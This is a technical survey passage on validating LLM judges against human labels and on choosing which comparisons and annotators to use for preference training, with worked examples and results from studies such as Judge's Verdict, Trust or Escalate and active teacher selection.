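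In many projects, different people label different items, so there is no fixed group of annotators from which to leave out one at a time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to this case. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement among the labels doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real tasks.

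Any such rule must also specify what happens when there are few labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. With only a few labels, almost any judge would pass. In the alternative annotator test, a judge with too few labels fails, which is the safer default when its verdicts will be used to train a model.

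### Fifty-four judges on one task

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 AI judges with people at Nvidia. Three trained annotators and every judge checked 1,994 answers against reference answers and marked each one wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six judges passed the first step, which required their scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average.

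A judge can rank answers in the same order as people but score them too harshly, so high correlation was not enough to place a judge in the top tier. The researchers also calculated each judge's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. The top tier had 27 judges. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average, and the other four agreed with the annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with each other.

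The number of judges in the top tier depends on the cut-off. It falls to 18 if judges can be no more than half a standard deviation below the human average, and rises to 29 if they can be up to one and a half below. Three annotators also form only three pairs, too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

The ranking shows why developers should test judges on their own task. Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation, while GPT-5-chat came 33rd. But the task came with reference answers and people agreed on it fairly easily, so doing well on it is little evidence of how well a judge can compare two essays.

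### How pooled labels flatter a judge

A common way to evaluate a judge is to combine several people's ratings into one label, measure the judge's agreement with that label, and compare the result with how well individual people agree with each other. This gives the judge an advantage, because the combined label contains much less noise than one person's rating.

Suppose half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects quality and the other half is independent noise. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge with as much noise as a person has a correlation of 0.67 with the average of nine people, so it looks better than a person when the two correlations are compared, although it is equally accurate. The fair comparison is with one person's correlation with the average of the other eight, which is also 0.67.

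*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in published tests of judges for software engineering. In one test, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, while the students had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. When the researchers instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40, which was higher than the judge's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

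Across nine comparisons covering code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and readability, the original study's best judge always scored below this matched human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges. Two methods that combine verdicts from several agents had mixed results. CodeVisionary, in which agents negotiate a score, scored 0.52 on readability. SE-Jury, which combines separate judging strategies, scored 0.46 on readability but −0.04 on whether commit messages explained why a change was made.

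Comparing AI judges with people only on disputed items also gives the judges a false advantage. On code summaries whose content three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median human rating, while people's agreement with each other was near zero. The low human figure was guaranteed because the researchers had selected items on which people disagreed.

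To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The person beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its apparent superiority on disputed items was no greater than a person's.

For developers who need a single score, He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items on which people agree. With three raters on a five-point scale, and all five scores equally common overall, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2.0. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get zero. The resulting score is 0 for a judge that rates at random and 1 for a judge that agrees with individual people as closely as they agree with each other. This weighting avoids penalizing a judge for taking a side where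 people are split, but it also ignores whether the judge can match [the spread of human opinion](#) on those items.

### Agreement within a prompt

A judge can agree well with people overall and still provide a poor training signal. Best-of-K selection and GRPO use the judge to compare outputs for the same prompt, but an overall correlation also reflects how well the judge and people agree on which prompts get better answers.

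The table shows an extreme case with two prompts and two answers to each.

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2, answer A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The overall correlation is 0.95, but the judge prefers the worse answer both times. Training on its scores would make the policy worse.

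*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with four answers to each. The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

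Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But with four answers and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

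Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart. A policy in training usually produces several answers of similar quality, so a developer should test the judge on answers like those.

Landesberg tested four other judges and a newer GPT model on 500 of the prompts. All five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 did best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. The reference scores came with the dataset and may not be human votes, so these results are better evidence of the gap between the two correlations than of how closely each judge matches people. Landesberg also didn't train a model on the scores.

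Measured agreement can also be too high when a developer tunes the judge on the items used to test it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. An automated process rewrote the judge's prompt until the judge gave the reference score for 80% of 15 directories. With the same prompt, it gave the reference score for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15, the judge matched about 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

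Part of this drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the rest. Even so, the items used to improve any judge's prompt can't also show how well that judge agrees with people.

### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

A biased judge can still help a developer estimate an average, such as the share of a policy's answers that people would accept. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human ones:

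estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human − judge) on the human-labelled sample.

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge then both label 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same policy. Both accept 134 and both reject 34. The judge alone accepts 26, and people alone accept 6. On these 200 answers, the judge accepts 80% and people accept 70%, so the correction is −10 points, and the estimate is that people would accept 68% of the policy's answers.

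| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 78% | 0.4 points |
| 200 human labels only | 70% | 3.2 points |
| Both combined | 68% | 2.8 points |

The judge's own estimate looks very precise but is probably about ten points too high. The combined estimate doesn't have this bias, and it is as precise as an estimate from about 270 human labels alone. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore added as much precision as about 70 more human labels would have.

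A refined version scales the judge's contribution according to how well it predicts the human labels. With a very large judged sample, the fraction of human labels the method saves equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In this example the correlation is 0.60, so the method saves 36% of the labels. Saving half would require a correlation of 0.71.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no method of combining a judge's verdicts with human labels can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly marks 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts then have a correlation of about 0.62 with the truth, which saves 39% of the human labels.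 The savings they measured in practice were below the limit of half.

The limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge is available. It doesn't apply when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker policy, or when a judge gets extra information that makes it more accurate, such as a reference answer or the result of running a program.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. A policy trained on the judge's scores would still learn the judge's bias. The correction also applies only to the kind of answers that people labelled, so a developer needs new labels once training has changed the policy.

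### Checking for drift during and after training

Developers can detect drift using both old and new human labels. They can't rely on agreement among the judges instead, because [scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share](#).

The same checks apply to a panel's combined verdict and a single judge's. A developer who also records each member's verdict can see which member has changed.

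The first check uses a fixed set of a few hundred human-labelled items that nobody uses to tune the judge's prompt. The developer has the judge score these items regularly. A change in the scores larger than the usual variation between repeated runs suggests that the judge or the software around it has changed.

Software faults can be easy to miss. In one of Wahi's experiments, the automated process replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the program recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to people's scores than the judge's real ratings were. Calculating kappa would have revealed the fault, since kappa is zero for a judge that always gives the same score. DeShong and colleagues recommend checking for missing, off-scale and constant scores before calculating agreement.

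Fixed items can't show how the judge handles outputs that the policy has only recently learned to write, so people need to label fresh samples from the current policy without seeing the judge's verdicts. Some prompts should have several sampled outputs, so that the developer can measure agreement within prompts.

At least two people should label the same part of each fresh sample. Suppose the judge's agreement with people falls from 80% to 70%. If people's agreement with each other has also fallen, from 82% to 72%, the outputs have probably become harder to compare. If people still agree with each other 82% of the time, the judge has probably become less reliable on the new outputs.

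A drop in agreement from 80% to 70% is hard to detect with small samples. With 100 items in each sample, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 300 items in each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the drop is fairly clear.

The developer should also break the results down by category, because a stable average can hide a large drop in agreement on one kind of question. If a category makes up 2% of outputs, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six examples of it. Drawing 50 examples from each important category solves this, but the developer should then weight the categories by their true shares when calculating the overall figure. Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately also helps, because they affect the policy's training differently.

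Before switching judges, the developer should have both the old and new judges score the fixed items and a fresh sample. Suppose that on 300 fixed items, the new judge is right on 20 that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 35 that the old one got right. Its accuracy is then 5 points lower, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the developer should collect more labels before using it. Even if the new judge is more accurate, the developer has to set any fixed score threshold again.

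## Deciding which comparisons people should label

A human verdict on two long answers can cost several hundred times as much as a language-model judge's, so people can usually label only a small share of the comparisons. In active learning, the developer chooses that share by using the partly trained model to find the comparisons whose labels should help it most, instead of collecting labels for a random sample before training.

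### The active-learning loop

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined active learning with DPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, their loop works as follows:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts at random and have the current policy write two outputs for each.
2. Score every pair with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful a label for that pair would be.
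3. Get labels for the 128 highest-scoring pairs.
4. Add them to the labels from earlier rounds, and retrain the policy from its original starting point on all of them.
5. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

Retraining from the start every round uses a lot of computation, which makes sense only if labels are the larger expense.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and quality gaps

Suppose three reward models estimate the probability that output A is better than output B, for three different pairs.

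| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good poems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar legal question | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| A clear answer and a muddled one | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.001 |

An acquisition function based on uncertainty favours pairs whose mean is close to 0.5, so it gives the poems and the legal question equal priority. But people would probably split on the poems too, so one more label would teach the models little. A function based on variance, which measures disagreement within the panel, favours the legal question, where the models have something to learn.

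An acquisition function based on the expected quality difference picks pairs with a large predicted gap, such as a clear answer and a muddled one. The models already have a firm prediction for these pairs, but Muldrew and colleagues argue that a label helps most when a firm prediction turns out to be wrong. DPO weights each pair by σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), where r is the score implied by the policy's probabilities. The weight is 0.95 if the policy favours the wrong output by three points, and 0.05 if it favours the right one by three points. In Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, choosing pairs with large predicted gaps turned up many confident mistakes.

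### Selection against random choice

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active learning on human comparisons of summaries. They trained an ensemble of reward models on 4,096 comparisons, choosing each from 16 random candidates. Picking the most uncertain candidate, or the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, was no better than picking at random.

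To find out why, Gleave and Irving treated the predictions of a reward model trained on the full dataset as correct, and checked whether the ensemble disagreed more where its own predictions were worse. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even with 42 members. All the members started from the same pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this made them too similar. In an earlier study, a related method had worked on most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks. Disagreement within a panel of judges from different developers might be a better guide to error.

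Muldrew and colleagues had more success with predicted quality gaps. The table shows how often the trained policy's output beat a reference, averaged over nine runs. The reference was the untrained policy's output for film reviews and a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Uncertainty | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% |
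| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty gave no clear benefit, given standard errors of around one point, while choosing them by quality gap helped modestly. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the results. The policies had fewer than a billion parameters.

These gains may not carry over to stronger models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar strategy on models of up to 7 billion parameters, choosing uncertain prompts first and then pairs with suitable predicted reward gaps. On two preference datasets, it found little or no benefit over random selection. The paper suggests that modern models have already learned a lot from pretraining and produce outputs varied enough that a random sample is informative. The paper tested only one strategy, so a better one may exist.

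### ActiveUltraFeedback and clear contrasts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and chose which two answers to compare. Thirty open models answered each prompt. An ensemble of small networks then predicted each answer's quality, with a margin of uncertainty, and an acquisition function used these predictions to pick two answers. A language-model judge, rather than a person, scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

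One of the new acquisition functions, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the largest plausible quality gap. Suppose the ensemble predicts a quality of 7 ± 1 for answer A, 3 ± 0.5 for B and 4 ± 2 for C. The largest plausible gap between A and B is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, and between A and C it is 8 − 2 = 6, so DeltaUCB picks A and C. The other new function, DRTS, draws plausible qualities at random from the ensemble's predictions and pairs an answer that gets a high value with one that gets a low value.

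The table shows how much training on each dataset improved an 8-billion-parameter model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column gives test results for a reward model trained on the same pairs. Both use a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and below 0.02 in the last column as noise.

| How the two answers were chosen | DPO | Reward model |
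|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the two answers likely to be best worked badly because they often differed little in quality.

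The fixed pairing in the last row complicates the case for active learning. It uses no labels, only the assumption that the larger Qwen model's answer is better, and still has the highest DPO average. DPO therefore seems to benefit from clear contrasts even when the label adds almost no information. Large predicted gaps are a good way to choose training pairs, but there is little reason to pay people to label those pairs, since a judge can usually label an obvious pair correctly. For reward models, the fixed pairing did much worse than random selection, probably because its pairs were too alike.

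### Sending split verdicts to people

A simpler approach is to have a panel judge everything and send people the items its judges disagree on. Kohli's results from a nine-judge panel on 1,000 sentence pairs show how many errors this would catch.

| Panel's verdict | Items | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| Split | 681 | 251 | 36.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28.0% |

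If people always gave the correct label, sending them the items on which the judges disagreed would fix 251 of the 280 errors and raise accuracy from 72.0% to 97.1%. But people would have to label more than two thirds of the items, and the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous would remain.

Suppose the developer can collect only 200 human labels. Labeling random items would fix about 56 errors, and labeling random split items would fix about 74. Moving 30 of the labels from split items to unanimous ones would lower the total to about 65, because people would find only about three errors among the 30 unanimous items.

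Those 30 labels are still worth buying, because without them the developer wouldn't know whether unanimous verdicts are ever wrong. They have about a 95% chance of including at least one unanimous error. Checking 100 unanimous items would estimate the error rate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Even a few unanimous errors can do a lot of damage if they follow a pattern, as when the twelve verdicts in Yue and Vance's experiment led a policy to refuse a whole category of questions. Once a checker spots a pattern, the developer can search for more examples.

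Human mistakes matter more when people check unanimous items. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, whether or not the panel is. On 100 unanimous items, the annotator would correct about seven of the panel's nine errors but also reject about 18 correct verdicts. The developer should therefore ask more people before overturning a unanimous verdict.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a random sample of human labels to decide when to rely on a judge. The sample includes items on which the judge is confident, so it also shows how often confident verdicts are wrong.

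The developer first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. The judge then gives a verdict and a confidence score for about 500 human-labelled items. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step for as long as the disagreement rate is safely below 15%.

Suppose at one threshold the judge is confident about 300 of the 500 items and disagrees with people on 36 of those 300, or 12%. The 90% upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate is about 14.8%, so the threshold passes. With 40 disagreements, the bound would be about 16.2% and the threshold would fail. Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets the target on new items of the same kind with at least 90% probability.

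The guarantee holds for almost any confidence score, but a poor score leaves more items without a verdict. The probability that a judge assigns to its own answer is usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead put a few labels from one annotator in the prompt, repeat this with the labels of several others, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is lower when these simulated annotators disagree. The method reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095 on a set of chatbot comparisons.

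To save money, the method queries Mistral-7B first and moves on to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, only when the previous model is not confident enough. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the item gets no verdict. The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Items that got a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
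| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Verdicts that came from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |

When GPT-4 judged every Chatbot Arena item, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the 85% agreement target. Accepting its verdicts only when its own confidence was at least 85% covered 95.2% of the items but met the target in only 0.1% of runs. Human labels were therefore needed to set the confidence threshold.

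The cheaper judges don't always save money, because each simulated annotator needs a separate call. On Chatbot Arena, five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per item. One simulated annotator cost about a third less than GPT-4 and covered 60.9% of the items.

A developer could send the items without a verdict to people, but people find them harder too. In a test on Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these items, compared with 90.2% on the others. Such items without a verdict may therefore need several human labels each.

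The guarantee holds on average across all accepted verdicts, so a judge can meet it and still be wrong about most items in a small category. The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the labelled sample. The method still met its targets when the answers came from models missing from that sample, but a policy's answers may shift more than that during training.

### Dividing labels between people and models

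In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) let the policy label the problems on which its answers are consistent. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. If six of them end in the same answer, the consistency is 6/8. One of those six becomes the chosen output, and a solution with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one. Pairs above a consistency threshold go straight into training. Thresholds of 4/8 to 5/8 worked best.

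In each of four rounds, an outside labeller received 300 pairs. Some were the pairs with the lowest consistency, and the rest had high consistency but involved problems that the policy represented internally in a different way from those it had already solved correctly. In the last round, on each of three datasets, more than 82% of these consistent but unusual pairs had the wrong label, a much higher share than random checks of consistent pairs found. A search like this could find a panel's unanimous errors with fewer labels than random checks, but the developer would still need a random sample to estimate how common such errors are.

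The experiment did not use human labels. The outside labeller was GPT-5, which had the correct answers in its prompt. The table shows the final accuracy of a Llama-3 8B policy.

| Training data | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 labels, random pairs | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 labels, best competing selection rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 labels, CoAct's selection | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
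| CoAct's selection plus the policy's own labels | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Full CoAct, which also writes new problems | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's selection alone did worse than the best competing rule on all three datasets, so its advantage came from the policy's own labels and the new problems. With Qwen3-4B, which could already solve 88% of the school problems, all methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on that dataset. This fits the finding that selection matters less for stronger models.

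Xu and colleagues also derive that if a model's labels are wrong at random with probability ε, each is worth about (1 − 2ε)² correct labels. A label with a 25% chance of being wrong is therefore worth about a quarter of a correct one, and 10,000 such labels plus 1,200 correct ones would be worth about 3,700 correct labels. This holds only for random errors, not for a bias such as a preference for long answers.

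Miranda and colleagues introduced hybrid-preference routing in 2024 as a way to choose the mix of human and AI labels directly. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform based on which comparisons were labelled by people and which by a judge. They then chose the mix with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on this mix were better than those trained on human or AI labels alone.

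### Using human labels to guide judges

Human labels can also improve a panel's verdicts on other comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model over eight rounds. Each round, they tested it on human-labelled pairs and retrieved unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or judged with low confidence. A panel of strong models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Afterwards, the panel and the trained reward models filtered tens of millions of public preference pairs without further human work.

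Fewer than 20 people supplied the human labels. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or around 100,000 in total. They followed detailed guidelines and could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Adding human guidance and retrieved examples raised the judges' agreement with these labels from 75% to 93% on objective comparisons and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. People working without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%. That comparison favours the judges somewhat, because the people who made the reference labels used such tools. Human guidance also improved the resulting reward models. In an earlier version of the project, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it.

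Liu and colleagues then compared their best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, with the combined verdicts of the models that helped label its data.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| RMB | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | 83.4 | 87.8 |
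| Average | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The panel did better on the two benchmarks that test mainly whether an answer is correct, and the reward model did better on the other five. The score of 88.6 came from an experimental version of the reward model that was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The standard version averaged about 85.8, slightly below the panel, but still beat the panel on the same five benchmarks.

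These results suggest using judges for answers they can check and saving human labels for preference questions. Liu and colleagues' annotators mostly did the reverse, giving priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs because even trained annotators often couldn't tell which answer was better in the others. Human labels may therefore be most useful on preference questions that judges get wrong but people can still agree on.

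## Choosing which human annotators to ask

The value of a label depends on who gives it as well as on which comparison it covers. Suppose a doctor picks the worse of two medical answers 5% of the time and a crowdworker does so 25% of the time. If their errors are random, the doctor's label is worth 0.81 correct labels and the crowdworker's 0.25, according to the earlier formula for noisy labels, (1 − 2ε)². The doctor's label is better value only if it costs less than about 3.2 times as much as the crowdworker's. But if the crowdworker's errors follow a pattern, such as trusting answers that sound confident, buying more crowdworker labels cannot replace the doctor's.

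Standard preference training ignores these differences, because its loss function treats all labels as if one person had given them. Developers still have to decide how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require and when to remove someone whose answers look odd. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), these choices vary widely across existing training pipelines, and the technical reports often explain them only partly or not at all.

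### Asking the most reliable annotator

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested the rule of asking whichever annotator is most reliable on each comparison. They trained simulated robots with PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward model from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Each of the four simulated annotators had a speciality, and an annotator's rationality parameter β was high for clips close to that speciality and low for others.

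The table shows the average final reward over five runs, out of a possible 1,000, with the standard deviation.

| Choice of annotator | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable for each comparison | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain in walking is clear. The gain in balancing is less than twice its standard error, because the runs varied so much.

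Some comparisons fell outside every annotator's speciality, so even the best annotator was unreliable on them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by pairing clips that resembled each other. In the balancing task, this lowered the average reward to 580, possibly because the reward model learns little from very similar clips. Choosing pairs by both similarity and disagreement among the reward models raised it to 794, but with five runs these differences could be due to chance.

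The larger problem is that the algorithm was given each annotator's true β for every comparison, which real developers would have to estimate. Daniels-Koch and Freedman present their result as a measure of how much is lost by ignoring expertise, and leave estimating β to later work.

### When a noisier annotator is more informative

Even when β is known, the most reliable annotator isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose one answer is better than another by either 3 points of utility or 1 point. An annotator with β = 50 picks the better answer almost every time in both cases, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. An annotator with β = 0.5 picks it 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% of the time if the gap is 1. Twenty-five independent judgments at β = 0.5 would split about 20 to 5 for a gap of 3 and 16 to 9 for a gap of 1, which is usually enough to tell the two gaps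 apart.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a selection rule. Their system keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each question, it calculates how each annotator's two possible answers would change this distribution, then picks the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error.

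The table applies this idea to two simple cases, using the variance of the system's belief as the measure of error.

| What the system doesn't know | Variance now | After asking β = 50 | After asking β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better (a gap of +2 or −2) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| How much better it is (a gap of 3 or 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The reliable annotator is far better for finding the order. Once the system has found the order, more answers from that annotator add no information, and answers from the noisier one become slightly useful.

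Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender, which had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness matter. For each of 100 random comparisons, it could choose from 21 annotators with β between 0 and 4. Averaged over 100 sets of true preferences, the recommender learned more accurately with the rule than when it always asked the annotator with the highest β, always asked one with β = 1, or chose at random. As expected, the rule selected high-β annotators at first and noisier ones as the recommender became less uncertain about the preferences.

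Some annotator noise helps in estimating the size of a gap, but the best annotator for this purpose still makes few mistakes. One answer provides β²p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the gap's size, where p is the probability that the annotator is right. This is greatest when p is about 92%.

The result also depends heavily on why annotators make mistakes. In the choice model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between the two answers grows. But an annotator who is distracted a fifth of the time makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the gap, so a developer can't use those mistakes to estimate its size. A developer also can't ask one person the same question 25 times, since most people will remember their first answer. It would often be easier to ask a careful annotator how much better one answer is.

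### The hidden utility bandit

Barnett and colleagues' system only learns. It ignores the annotators' fees and never has to decide when to stop asking and start acting. Freedman and colleagues include both decisions in what they call a hidden utility bandit. In statistics, a bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, called arms after the levers of slot machines. This version has five parts:

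- items, each with a utility that the system can't see;
- arms, each of which produces items at random with fixed but unknown probabilities;
- annotators, who share one utility function but differ in β and in price;
- a rule for choosing which two items an annotator compares, which was random in the tests;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks an annotator. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and receives the item's utility, but doesn't learn what that utility is. If it asks an annotator, it pays for the answer and learns which of two items the annotator prefers.

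One example is a system that recommends machine-learning conferences to a student. There are three kinds of paper, with utilities of 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory. At ICLR, 80% of the papers are applications and 20% are theory, so the average utility is 6.6. At ICML, 20% are applications and 80% are benchmarks, so the average is 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be the better choice. The three kinds rank in the same order in both cases, so the system has to learn the size of the gaps between their utilities.

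### How the system plans its questions

Freedman and colleagues convert the bandit into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions in sequence without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state consists of the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities, and it never changes. At each step, the system either pulls an arm, which earns the arm's expected utility, or asks an annotator, which costs the fee. The system starts with a probability for every possible state and updates them with Bayes' rule after each item or answer it sees.

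An exact solution would take too much computation, so the system uses a planner called POMCPOW. Before each step, the planner repeatedly draws a possible state from the system's current beliefs and simulates a sequence of actions and observations. To estimate what happens beyond the simulated steps, it assumes the system will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point. The system then takes the action with the highest average total reward across the simulations. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answers would improve later choices by more than the question costs. Freedman and colleagues call this method active teacher selection, because the reward-learning literature calls annotators teachers.

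The method needs a value of β for each annotator. Suppose the developer knows which of two items is better, and an annotator picks the worse one with probability P. Rearranging the choice model gives

β = ln(1/P − 1) / gap.

If one annotator picks the worse item in a pair 18% of the time and another does so 5% of the time, their log-odds of picking the better item are 1.52 and 2.94. The developer can therefore calculate that the second annotator's β is about 1.9 times the first's without knowing the gap between the items. This works only if both annotators judge the same pair often enough to estimate these percentages.

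In simulations with two annotators whose true values were 0.01 and 1.0, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The estimates are accurate enough to spot someone who is guessing but too rough to rank two decent annotators.

A developer can also estimate reliability during training. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) collected feedback from several simulated trainers of varying skill, estimated each one's reliability as answers arrived and weighted their feedback by it. Their system requested feedback only on the actions it was least certain about, which sped up learning in most tasks. The tasks were small games and a simulation of blood-glucose control. Each trainer had a fixed chance of being right, so unlike the choice model with β, this model can't use error rates to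 estimate how much better one option is than another.

### The conference test

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on 20 versions of the conference problem, running each version 25 times for 1,000 steps. Three professors served as free annotators, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The main baselines chose at random between asking a question and recommending a conference for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then always recommended the conference that looked best.

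Active teacher selection earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the papers' utilities most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the baselines with 100 and 200 steps of exploration, but made fewer queries early on.

The comparison put the baselines at a disadvantage because they relied on the middle professor. With β = 0.01, that professor prefers an application paper to a theory paper only 51.7% of the time, despite a gap of 7. A fixed schedule that used the professor with β = 50 would have been a fairer test of whether choosing when to ask matters.

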